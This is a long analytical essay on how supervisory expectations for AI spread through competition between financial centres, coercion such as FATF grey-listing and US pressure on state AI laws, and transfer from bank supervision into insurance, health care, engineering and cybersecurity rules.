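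Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a less cooperative process, in which governments and companies each act strategically. They start with a game inside one country, where the government decides whether to regulate and companies then comply or evade. If companies evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies may eventually leave the market. Google and Meta, for example, left China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

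The second game is between countries. The three describe a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation in *AI regulation* (2025), the academic version of their work. If countries tolerate differences between their rules, companies can move to wherever the rules suit them. If each country insists on its own rules, companies may have to build a separate product for each market and lose economies of scale. Four outcomes are possible: different national rules that coexist without much trouble, international harmonisation, one powerful jurisdiction setting the standard for all, or a breakdown into separate national markets.

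The three consider a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. They expect countries to insist on their own rules where national interests are greatest, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate elsewhere when it benefits them. They also warn that companies might capture the regulators and harmonise rules on their own lax terms. When they wrote, the United States had just turned towards lighter regulation and the EU had yet to respond. The EU has since kept most of its rules but delayed the expensive ones. This is a smaller retreat than regulatory capture would suggest, but a larger one than a Brussels effect would.

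Bank supervision fits the first of their four outcomes best. A bank can't easily evade a supervisor who has access to its files, and banks can usually bear the cost of adapting to local expectations. Different national expectations can therefore coexist for a long time without driving banks away or forcing supervisors to agree.

### Rival financial centres

Singapore, London, Hong Kong and New York compete for banks, investment funds and skilled staff. Some of their supervisors have an official duty to take this competition into account. One of MAS's objectives under Singapore's legislation is to grow the country as an internationally competitive financial centre. Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the PRA and the FCA a secondary objective of supporting the economy's international competitiveness and growth. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's functions include helping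 to maintain the city's status as an international financial centre. These duties make a competitive motive plausible, but they don't show that it influenced any particular guidance on AI.

How much a financial centre can gain from lighter guidance depends on which kinds of business can move. A bank that lends to households in Singapore answers to MAS for those loans wherever its AI team is based. Trading and fund management are more mobile. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of a hedge fund that moves its assets out of the EU because a rule has made a financial product more expensive there.

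The cost of moving can keep even mobile firms where they are. Suppose AI guidance costs a trading firm $400,000 a year more in one centre than in another, and moving would cost $5 million. The move would take twelve and a half years to pay for itself. The same $400,000 could still determine where the firm opens its next office, because a new office has no moving costs. Supervisors may therefore notice the competition too late if they wait for existing firms to leave, though they will overestimate it if they believe every threat to do so.

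### Bowman's case for a lighter touch

Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve has been the most prominent advocate of lighter supervision for low-risk AI. She had earlier urged bank regulators to give up "an overly cautious mindset" towards new technology, according to American Banker's *Fed's Bowman*. Ten days after the American agencies replaced their model guidance with SR 26-2, she explained why the new guidance left out generative and agentic AI, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies might need a different approach that encouraged innovation.

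None of these reasons concerns rival financial centres. Bowman did mention "a level playing field" in the same speech, but she was talking about her international work. She wanted expectations for AI to be more consistent across countries, especially where foreign expectations are incompatible with those of a bank's home country. An American bank with a branch in Singapore, for example, would save money if Singapore's expectations resembled the American ones. Bowman would probably like other countries to move towards the American position, but she did not say so.

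Bowman then explained the principle behind the lighter touch at an FSB event in July. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she said that controls should depend on how a firm uses AI and whether that use is material to its business or legal obligations. She wanted less supervision of lower-risk uses and allowances for smaller institutions, but also "appropriate safeguards, especially for higher-risk applications". Orrick reports that she has separately said AI raises more substantial legal difficulties when it directly affects credit decisions about individual customers than in other uses.

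This principle is sensible, because a tool that drafts meeting minutes doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that rejects loan applications. But SR 26-2 doesn't follow it consistently, because it excludes generative and agentic AI regardless of how a bank uses them. Bowman's argument supports the exclusion less well than it supports the OCC's later framework, which sorts AI by its possible consequences.

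Lighter expectations also spread differently from strict ones. A bank that meets Singapore's standard everywhere will usually satisfy a laxer American standard too, so market forces can spread the stricter standard abroad. They can't spread the laxer one, because a bank that followed it everywhere would fall short of what MAS expects. The American approach can spread only if other supervisors loosen their own guidance, which makes international committees especially useful to a country that wants lighter rules. Bowman chaired the committee behind the FSB's voluntary practices.

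### Other authorities after SR 26-2

Singapore is the clearest test of whether other supervisors followed the Americans. MAS proposed its AI guidelines five months before SR 26-2 and finalised them almost six months after, so it had time to copy the exclusion if it feared that banks would move their AI work to New York.

MAS kept generative AI and agents within the scope of its final guidelines. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, described the approach as based on principles that firms could apply proportionately as AI evolved. Like Bowman, Gan emphasized proportionality, but MAS used it to adjust the controls on generative AI, whereas the American agencies removed generative AI from their guidance.

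The extra year that MAS gave firms for life-cycle controls could be a competitive concession, but a supervisor without rivals might also have allowed more time. If MAS had mainly wanted to match the United States, it would more likely have relaxed its expectations for generative AI and agents, where American guidance had become much lighter.

The Commission proposed the EU's delay in November 2025, five months before SR 26-2 appeared, so the proposal was not a response to the American guidance, even though the delay became law three months after it. Both decisions may reflect the same wider pressure. CERRE describes American federal AI policy as above all an effort to win a race with China, and EU leaders were worried about falling behind both countries.

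It is too early to draw conclusions about Britain, Canada and Japan, which issued their guidance on models before April 2026. Supervisors seldom revise such texts, and Canada's OSFI took eight years to replace its 2017 guideline. Canada is probably more exposed to American competition than Singapore is, because several of its largest banks also own large banks in the United States. From May 2027, those groups will have to follow a Canadian guideline that covers generative AI, while their American subsidiaries work under guidance that excludes it. They could keep separate standards, apply the Canadian one throughout, or press OSFI to adopt the American exclusion. If OSFI adopted it and cited its banks' competitive position, its competitive motive would be stated rather than inferred from the timing.

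## Coercion by governments, lenders and standard-setters

Coercion differs from competition in that a stronger body might punish a country for its choices. If Canada's bank supervisor keeps generative AI in its guideline, Canada may lose some business to the United States through competition, but nobody is punishing it. Coercive pressure takes five main forms.

| Form | Who applies it | Cost of refusing | How to observe it |
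|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hierarchy | A lawmaker above the adopter, such as the EU | Court cases and fines | Statutes and court records |
| Conditional money | An international lender or a federal government | The loan or grant | Loan agreements and grant terms |
| Market exclusion | A large economy, or banks and investors acting on their own | Lost customers, slower and more expensive payments | Access rules and data on cross-border payments |
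| Trade threats | A government with a large import market | Tariffs, often on unrelated goods | Public statements and the timing of concessions |
| Public grading | A body that sets a standard and assesses countries against it | A bad reputation, and more if lenders or banks react | Published grades, followed by changes in the law |

Observers will miss some of this pressure. A government that gives in privately leaves little trace, while one that resists makes the news.

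### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 governments created it in 1989. It has 39 members, about 65 staff and no binding authority, but its network of regional bodies extends its standards to more than 200 economies, according to Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*.

Assessors visit each country and grade it against the standards. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing and gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF names it publicly. Most of these countries go on what outsiders call the grey list. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) says grey-listed countries have committed to fix their deficiencies "swiftly" and within agreed timeframes.

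Banks treat grey-listed countries with caution, although FATF doesn't tell them to avoid these countries. Their own regulators fine them for failing to screen customers, and the list is a simple guide to which customers are risky. The political scientist Julia Morse puts such fines at close to $2 billion in 2021. A bank in London might hold up a payment from Manila while it asks for more documents, or stop dealing with a Philippine bank. The Philippine bank then has a reason to lobby its own government for stricter laws, something banks seldom do. In the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pressed for reform.

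Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted strong laws against financing terrorism after FATF issued the first list of this kind in February 2010. Almost all the listed countries had such a law within 60 months, compared with about 25% of the unlisted ones. In 2009, none of the listed countries had a strong law, while about 20% of the countries that FATF never listed did.

Morse counts only about 20 countries with strong laws in 2009 and more than 100 some six years later. That timing fits the list much better than the attacks of 11 September 2001, a common shock that could have produced the same laws without a list. The comparison between listed and unlisted countries is imperfect, because FATF selected countries with weak laws and told them what to fix. But some unlisted countries probably passed laws to stay off the list, which would make its effect look smaller than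 it was. This is strong evidence that listing changed laws, though Zerden points out that Morse did not test whether listing reduced illicit money flows.

### How much listing costs

Researchers disagree about whether countries listed by FATF suffer the financial penalty that is supposed to make them comply. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that banks moved resources away from listed countries. Researchers who later repeated the analysis found that missing data had cut the sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When they included all 47, along with 88 countries that were never listed, the estimated fall in cross-border bank lending shrank from about 14% to about 2%, which could easily be due to chance.

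Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, reached a different result using data from around the dates when FATF publishes its decisions. They estimate that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $650 million to $1.3 billion for a country that produces $50 billion a quarter. They also cite Collin and colleagues, who found from payment messages between banks that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer.

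The penalty is therefore probably real for some countries and some kinds of payment, but its size is uncertain. That uncertainty matters less for the spread of laws than for lending. A finance minister has to decide before knowing what listing will cost, so a widespread belief that it is ruinous may be enough to make the minister adopt the laws. When a minister acts on that belief because every other minister holds it, the process is close to emulation.

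### Grades for bank supervision

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank grade how well countries supervise their banks. Their assessors compare a country's laws and practices with the Basel Committee's core principles for banking supervision and rate its compliance with each principle on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. A poor rating carries no automatic penalty, and the detailed report is normally published only with the government's consent. The pressure increases if the country later needs a loan, because the IMF can make better supervision a condition.

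Lenders' conditions have a mixed record, although the research Gilardi reviews concerns pensions rather than banks. Sarah Brooks found no relationship between World Bank lending and pension reform in Latin America, the OECD or post-communist countries. Weyland found that even weak governments that depended on the lenders' money rejected important parts of their advice. These results may understate lenders' influence, because lenders concentrate on the most reluctant governments. Other governments welcome the pressure, since they can blame a foreign lender for an unpopular reform they wanted anyway. The loan agreement would then look like evidence of coercion even though the government had chosen the reform itself.

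### No such lever for AI guidance

Countries face no comparable pressure to adopt supervisory expectations for AI. FATF does not grade countries on them, and the FSB's 12 practices are voluntary. The closest equivalent is the expectation in the Basel core principles that supervisors make sure banks independently validate their risk-measurement models. An assessor could mark a country down for neglecting this, but it hardly covers chatbots or AI agents.

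An international body could easily start grading countries on AI supervision, but it would struggle to attach financial consequences to a bad grade. The FATF grey list influences banks because regulators may fine a bank over a customer from a listed country. A London bank does not risk a fine for accepting a payment from a country without AI guidance, so it has no reason to delay the payment.

Governments have nevertheless used other kinds of pressure to influence AI rules. The EU has imposed duties on national supervisors, while the United States has mostly tried to stop other governments' rules.

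### The AI Act and national supervisors

The AI Act applies in every EU member state without further national legislation. When a bank or insurer uses a high-risk AI system in its financial services, the Act by default makes the national financial supervisor responsible for checking that the system complies. High-risk uses include credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance. A government may give the job to another suitable authority, but it must make sure the job is done. The European Commission can take a government that ignores the Act to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines.

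Governments have responded more with delay than with open refusal. They were slow to name authorities, then delayed further through the Digital Omnibus. In late 2026 the Act still gives supervisors a role, but they will have no credit-scoring duties to enforce until December 2027.

Whether this counts as coercion depends on whose choice is at issue. The member states negotiated the Act and had a vote on it, but their financial supervisors did not. A supervisor in Lisbon that would have preferred non-binding guidelines like Singapore's still has to enforce the Act if its government assigns it that role.

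### The order against state AI laws

President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and aims to stop states from enacting or enforcing laws that conflict with that policy. It singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says may force AI models to produce false results.

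The order relies on lawsuits and money. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws were to lose non-deployment funds from a $42 billion federal broadband programme, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These funds are the money left over after paying to build networks. Other federal agencies were to consider giving grants to states that already had such laws only if those states promised not to enforce them during the grant period.

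Six months later, the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld any money, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. State legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. In Illinois, a bill requiring developers of large AI models to hire independent auditors passed almost unanimously, and the governor signed it in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. States retreated from some broader bills, but the Associated Press attributes this to governors who thought the bills would hold back the industry, a motive closer to competition than to coercion.

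The vagueness of the threat probably helped the states. Suppose a state stands to lose $200 million in broadband money and values its AI law at $60 million. If it sees a 20% chance that the federal government will act, the expected loss is $40 million, and it keeps the law. At 50%, the expected loss is $100 million, and it gives in. The federal government could therefore add to the pressure without raising the penalty, by naming the laws it objects to and withholding one grant. In the research on EU enlargement that Gilardi reviews, candidate countries' responses likewise depended partly on how clear the EU's demands were and how soon the reward would come.

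The broadband money has been slow to arrive in any case, and states have little reason to fear losing money when they have no date for receiving it. About $20 billion was still on hold at the end of June, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September, NTIA began taking applications to use leftover funds for places that earlier rounds had missed, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that more guidance on non-deployment funds was not coming soon.

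California faced a much more definite condition from the same programme, although it concerned internet regulation, not AI. Dayen (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that the state had until 1 November to accept a $1.42 billion grant, and that accepting would prevent it from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. The grant is worth about $101 million for each of those years. Neenan (2026) reports in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that a letter from the state's utility regulator about the conditions did not sway the federal agency. States might find a similar federal offer over an AI law, with a fixed sum and a deadline, harder to ignore than the December order.

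Congress could also override state AI laws directly. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Meanwhile, New York has opened registration under its law on large AI developers, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*).

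The order has had little visible effect on supervisory expectations. It targets state laws, not guidance such as the NAIC's bulletin. Mississippi adopted the bulletin seven months after the order, and the state bank supervisors' association released its resource for examiners two months after that.

### Trade pressure on digital rules

American trade pressure led Canada to abandon a digital services tax in June 2025. The Canadian government was due to start collecting the tax, mostly from large American technology companies, on 30 June. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and threatened new tariffs. Two days later, Canada announced that it would repeal it. Canada sells about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it could not easily refuse. The case concerns a tax rather than a supervisory expectation, but it is unusually clear evidence of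 coercion because the demand and the threat were public and the concession came so quickly.

The demands on the EU are broader and the results less clear. In a February 2025 memorandum, the White House threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that burden American technology companies. In a joint statement that August, the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would charge large online services for the traffic they generate. Both sides also agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU did not agree to repeal the AI Act, which remains law in late 2026. American pressure was at most one of several reasons the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties.

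CERRE recommends that the EU work with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore to develop an alternative to the American and Chinese approaches. An alliance could make it easier for each member to refuse American demands, since the United States would have to threaten all of them at once. But these countries depend heavily on foreign AI companies, as CERRE acknowledges, and any of them might still prefer a separate deal.

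### Whether coerced rules last

A government that adopts a rule only to avoid a penalty has no reason to keep it once the penalty disappears. But the rule may create agencies, jobs and habits that outlast the penalty.

The EU's eastern enlargement is a good case for comparing these views. Mattli and Plümper, whose work Gilardi cites, estimated that the prospect of joining the EU explained about 40% of the variation in regulatory quality among post-communist countries. If nothing else had sustained the reforms, compliance should have fallen after eight of these countries joined in 2004. But Ulrich Sedelmeier (2008), in *After Conditionality*, found that in their first four years of membership, the new members complied with EU law better than almost all the old members. He attributed this partly to the administrative capacity they had built to join. This gives some support to the view that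 institutions last, but the new members were still under pressure to comply because they could now be taken to court.

Gilardi reports that EU conditions lost much of their force after 2004 because compliance, especially on minority rights, was too politically damaging in later candidate countries such as Serbia and Turkey. Pressure may produce lasting rules mainly where a government can adopt them without serious political damage.

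The grey list offers evidence for both sides. Panama returned to the list after leaving it. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, whom Lagarda and Verastegui cite, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* gives more weight to poverty, since governments with few resources often have to put food, health and basic security first. But a return to the list doesn't prove that a country abandoned its reforms. FATF now assesses how well laws work as well as whether they exist, so a country could keep every law it passed and still fail the assessment.

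Some of what FATF demanded seems likely to last. Nearly every country now has a financial intelligence unit, a government office that processes banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Banks have also hired large compliance departments. Morse cites estimates that compliance costs $31–32 billion in the United States and Canada alone. The people who do this work have a stake in keeping the rules, even if their government loses interest. European supervisors may develop a similar stake in the AI Act if they hire AI specialists before December 2027.

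The financial damage can also outlast the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40–70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. This gives governments a stronger reason to avoid being listed than to comply once they are on the list.

Coercion that blocks a rule has less lasting effects than coercion that imposes one. A later president can revoke the December 2025 order, just as Trump revoked his predecessor's AI policy. A state that had only promised not to enforce its AI law could resume enforcement when the grant ended. But after a pause as long as California's 14 years, the state might have no officials left who knew how to enforce the law, and companies would have built their products without having to follow it.

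## How expectations move from finance into other sectors

A regulator of hospitals or pipelines could copy a bank supervisor for the same reasons that bank supervisors copy one another, but it seems to do so less readily. The best evidence concerns the creation of regulatory agencies, not the guidance they issue. *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies* (Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín, 2011) records when 48 countries set up agencies in 15 sectors between 1966 and 2007, and compares the influence of other countries with that of other sectors.

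### Sectors and countries as channels

Combining each country with each sector gives 720 places where an agency could exist. The three researchers counted an agency if it was organisationally separate from any ministry and focused on regulation. They did not measure how independent it was. *Актуално емпирично изследване върху процеса на регулаторната агенцификация в света*, Atanasov's detailed Bulgarian review of the study, explains that they used logistic regression. This method estimates how each influence changes the odds that a country without an agency in some sector will create one in a given year. The model also accounts for the country's wealth, its population and the number of institutions that can block policy changes.

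A government considering whether to create an electricity regulator might look at electricity regulators abroad, or at its own regulators in telecoms and banking. It might also respond to the general spread of regulatory agencies in countries it trades with or resembles, or to their spread in other sectors worldwide.

Regulators of the same sector abroad had the most influence. The odds of a new agency were about 40 times higher in the sector with the most existing agencies than in the sector with the fewest, and about 10 times higher in the country with the most than in the country with the fewest. If the starting chance were 0.5% a year, the sector effect would raise it to about 17% and the country effect to about 5%. The other two channels were weaker.

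Finance led other sectors in setting up agencies. By 2007 more than 94% of the possible places in finance had one, against 74% in utilities and 61% in social regulation, which includes food and workplace safety. The earlier study *Toward a Latin American regulatory state?* (Jordana and Levi-Faur, 2006) traces the autonomous agency model to Europe's independent central banks. Until 1990, agencies spread only between similar sectors. After that, they also began to spread between dissimilar ones, as the number of new agencies rose from about four a year to 23.

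The figure of 40 may be too high. Many governments privatised electricity and telephone companies in the 1990s and needed someone to regulate them. The model's yearly controls remove shocks that affected every sector, but not one like this that affected only a few. Creating an agency is also a much bigger commitment than issuing a guideline. Still, the ranking fits the spread of SR 11-7, the 2011 American guidance on banks' models, which reached bank supervisors in London and Ottawa with much of its content intact. The ranking also suggests that ideas cross between sectors mostly within one country, so an American health regulator is more likely to borrow from American bank supervisors than from MAS.

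### Contracts with suppliers

Expectations can spread from finance to another industry through contracts, without any decision by that industry's regulator. Supervisors hold a bank responsible for what it buys, as MAS does for third-party AI, so the bank asks its suppliers for whatever examiners will ask of it. In June 2023 the three US federal banking agencies advised banks to negotiate terms on performance, audits, subcontractors, access to information and termination. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes many such terms compulsory. If a technology supplier supports a critical function, the contract must let both the bank and its supervisor inspect the supplier.

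Suppose a company sells software that scores applicants to 40 banks and 400 landlords. The banks insist on a description of the training data, the results of independent tests and notice of each update. Once the company has prepared these documents, it can send them to the landlords with almost no extra work. But the landlords do not get the banks' right to inspect the company, and few of them employ anyone who could tell from a test report that the software's data included hardly any self-employed tenants.

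GFMA complained to the FSB that large AI providers can refuse terms that a small software company would accept. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* deals with part of this problem. From January 2027, it requires developers of tools for important decisions about people to describe each tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and to give instructions for monitoring it. The law covers lending, insurance, jobs, housing, education, health care and government services, so a landlord will be entitled to information that a bank previously had to negotiate for. The duty applies only if the developer marketed, sold or configured the tool for such decisions. A general chatbot is not covered if its maker does not intend it for such decisions and its usage policy prohibits them.

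The same law voids any contract clause that shifts one party's liability for its own illegal discrimination to the other party. So a bank can require its supplier to test for bias, but can't make the supplier pay for the bank's own discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

### General standards

Ideas from finance can spread through standards written for all industries, without the banking vocabulary. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in any organisation. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The accompanying playbook recommends effective challenge and lists SR 11-7 among its references, so a manufacturer that follows it may be using an idea from bank supervision without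 knowing it.

The framework returned to finance in February 2026 as a version with 230 control objectives. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes this version as adapted to financial firms' operations, regulation and consumer protection duties. Financial regulators and an industry council developed it together, along with a common vocabulary for AI. The extra detail suits firms that face examinations, because a control objective gives a bank's auditors something specific to look for, while a general aim, such as measuring a system's performance, leaves the bank to decide what to record.

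NIST and bank supervisors take ideas from each other, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. The same is true of agreement between the FSB and MAS.

Certification gives companies a commercial reason to adopt a standard. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation manages AI in line with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. A hospital might ask a software supplier for the certificate because checking it is quicker than testing the software. The certificate shows that the supplier has procedures for managing AI, but not that a particular model works.

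### Staff, auditors and consultants

The professional norms that DiMaggio and Powell described can also cross sectors, for example when a model validator moves from a bank to a hospital group. Accounting and consulting firms have a financial reason to spread banks' methods, because they can resell the checklists they have already developed for banks.

This route is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies banks' model risk management to engineering. Forest works at a credit research centre in Edinburgh, and three of Forest's co-authors have posts at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Researchers could test this route by comparing hospitals that hired former bank risk managers with similar hospitals that did not.

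### Laws that accept financial supervision as sufficient

Under an arrangement known as deemed compliance, some general laws treat a firm as compliant if it satisfies its financial supervisor. Legislators rely on the financial rules instead of copying them.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system that covers 13 subjects, from design control to record-keeping. According to the European Commission's *Article 17*, a financial institution meets this requirement for all but three subjects by complying with EU financial law on internal governance. The three are managing the AI system's risks, monitoring it once it is in use and reporting serious incidents. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model can therefore rely on its existing governance for ten subjects but has to meet the Act's own requirements on these three. The aim is to avoid overlaps,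 according to a recital in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act. Other regulated companies get less relief. A maker of medical devices, for example, may fold the Act's requirements into its existing quality system but still has to meet all of them.

Colorado's 2024 AI law had a broader exception. A bank could claim full compliance if examiners supervised it under guidance at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* calls this exemption "murky", and the replacement law removes it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the old law was meant to cover decisions about access to finance and health care but exempted many of the organisations that make them.

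The exemption was also weak because it depended on bank guidance staying strict. The federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 a month before Colorado's governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. The new guidance excludes generative AI and examiners do not enforce it, so a bank would have struggled to argue that it was equivalent to a state law that covered generative AI. Any legislature that relies on another authority's standard risks having that authority weaken it.

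Under the new law, a bank can use its federal notice to a rejected borrower to meet Colorado's requirements only if the notice "also satisfies" the state's own rules. Cooley describes the provision more broadly, as a safe harbour for any bank that sends the federal notice. Federal law requires the bank to give its main reasons for refusing credit, such as a short credit history. Colorado also requires an explanation of the software's role and instructions for finding out who developed it and what kinds of personal data it used, all of which the bank can include in the same letter.

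Insurers are still deemed compliant, except when they use AI in employment decisions. Colorado already has a law on insurers' algorithms, so the state can control both standards. Hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are also exempt from most of the new act. This exemption is harder to defend, because complying with a privacy law does little to show whether a predictive tool works.

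The 2024 law had also required companies to run a risk management programme and carry out yearly impact assessments. These two requirements were its closest parallels to bank guidance, and the new law drops both. It still requires notices, records, correction of personal data and human review on request. The reviewer needs training, relevant evidence and authority to overrule the system.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the new statute's starting date, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. LawFuel reported that a court's stay on enforcing the old law also covered the new one.

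### A cybersecurity rule that left New York

Cybersecurity has a longer record of this kind of transfer. In March 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services put into effect a binding cybersecurity regulation for the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. That October, the NAIC adopted a model law on insurers' data security. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed revising its Safeguards Rule on customer data and named both texts as its main sources. It finished the revision in 2021.

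New York's requirements included multi-factor authentication, in which users give a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

| | New York, 2017 | NAIC model law, 2017 | FTC Safeguards Rule, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When firms need it | For access to internal networks from outside | An optional way to control access to nonpublic information | For access to any information system |
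| How firms can avoid it | The head of information security approves equivalent controls in writing | The firm decides which listed security measures are appropriate | A designated "qualified individual" approves equivalent controls in writing |
| Who has to comply | Firms licensed by the department | Insurers and other licensees, in states that enact it | Nonbank lenders, tax preparers, car dealers that arrange loans, and others |

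The NAIC made the requirement optional, probably because a model law has to pass in many state legislatures. Under a drafting note, a firm that complies with New York's rule should also count as complying with the model law, which is another case of deemed compliance. More than 20 states have since enacted versions of the model law. Federal pressure may have helped, because the Treasury recommended in 2017 that Congress step in if states did not act within five years.

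The FTC restored the obligation and extended it to people already inside the company's network. It kept New York's exception almost word for word, including the phrase "reasonably equivalent or more secure access controls". New York's 2023 amendments then extended its requirement to any information system, effective November 2025. New York may have taken the stronger version from the FTC, although the same wave of cyberattacks could have led both regulators to it.

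Learning from New York's results played little part in the FTC's decision. Two of the agency's five commissioners objected in 2019 that the state's rule was too new for anyone to know how well it worked. The rule spread to new industries largely because federal law defines "financial institution" broadly enough to include car dealers that arrange loans.

The FTC borrowed text from New York's rule but does not have the same powers to enforce it. New York can examine the firms it regulates, and in 2021 it fined National Securities Corporation $3 million in a case that included a failure to use multi-factor authentication. The FTC does not routinely examine car dealers and generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the Safeguards Rule. A dealer's written duty is stricter than that of a firm New York regulates, but the dealer is much less likely to have to prove that it complies.

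### Predictive tools in hospitals

Hospitals use predictive models for decisions at least as serious as a bank's. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a warning system from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It also raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. An independent test of the kind SR 11-7 recommends could have shown these problems before doctors received the alerts.

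The federal office that certifies health-record software introduced something similar in a 2024 rule. From January 2025, suppliers of certified software had to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including its purpose, its training data and how it was tested for validity and fairness. They also had to manage the tool's risks and publish a summary of how they did so. The rule's risk categories resemble NIST's more than SR 11-7's, so any influence from banking was probably indirect.

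The main difference from banking is that the health rule gave the duties to the supplier, whereas a bank that buys a model is expected to validate it. The rule did not require a hospital to read the 31 facts or test the tool on its own patients. The Michigan results show why local tests matter, since the model performed much worse there than in Epic's own figures.

In December 2025 the same federal office proposed removing these requirements, less than a year after they took effect. The bank agencies withdrew SR 11-7 four months later. One decision did not necessarily influence the other, because the same administration was pressing agencies across the government to cut regulation.

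### Model risk in engineering

Di Francesco and colleagues combine the PRA's five principles for banks' models with ALARP, a British safety principle that requires a company to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". That is the point at which the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. They also express model risk as a sum of money. For each possible condition of a component, they multiply the cost of each model output by its probability and add up the results. They then weight the totals by how common each condition is.

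The example is a model that looks for defects in X-rays of welds. It classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. The paper compares three ways of using it: an inspector checks every image at £350 per image, the model decides alone, or the model decides but sends suspected cracks and incomplete welds to an inspector. For a sound weld, the expected cost is £350 with full inspection, about £93 with the model alone and £44 with the mixed approach. For every kind of defective weld, full inspection is cheapest because the model might miss the defect.

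This holds even for incomplete welds, although the model recognised all 60 in the test. Because a small test might not reveal every mistake, the statistical method still gives a chance of about 1 in 64 that the model passes an incomplete weld as sound. Under the paper's assumptions, an undetected incomplete weld costs about £97,500 on average. The expected loss is therefore about £1,500 per incomplete weld, far more than the inspector's fee.

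The same model, with the same error rates, can be worth using on one project and not on another. Suppose a pipeline has 1,000 welds, and its defects are divided equally among the three types. If 950 welds are sound, the mixed approach costs about £217,000 and full inspection £425,000. If only 800 are sound, the mixed approach costs about £738,000 and full inspection £650,000.

The method also limits how much to spend on testing. For 100 incomplete welds, better knowledge of the model's reliability is worth at most £5,107, so a test that costs more is not worth running. SR 11-7 told banks to test important models more thoroughly but did not include a calculation like this, which a bank could use.

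The paper shows that the ideas can transfer but doesn't show that any company has adopted them. Its figures are based on an inspector who never makes a mistake, an assumption the paper calls unrealistic. This assumption favours human inspection, so the model might be worth using on more projects than the example suggests.

### What other sectors lack

A bank with 10,000 small-business loans can compare its model's predictions with 300 actual defaults after one year. An engineering company may not see any welds fail in that time. To be 95% confident that a model misses fewer than one defective weld in 1,000, the company would need to test it on about 3,000 defective welds without a miss. Hospitals have plenty of patients, but treatment obscures the results. If an alert leads a doctor to prevent sepsis, the alert can look like a false alarm in the record.

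Examiners are also scarcer outside finance. Colorado's new law covers seven areas of life, and the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the law's first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee. An office with so few staff can respond to complaints but can't routinely read companies' test reports. HSE does have inspectors, and hospitals face accreditation visits, but the people who carry out these checks may lack expertise in models.

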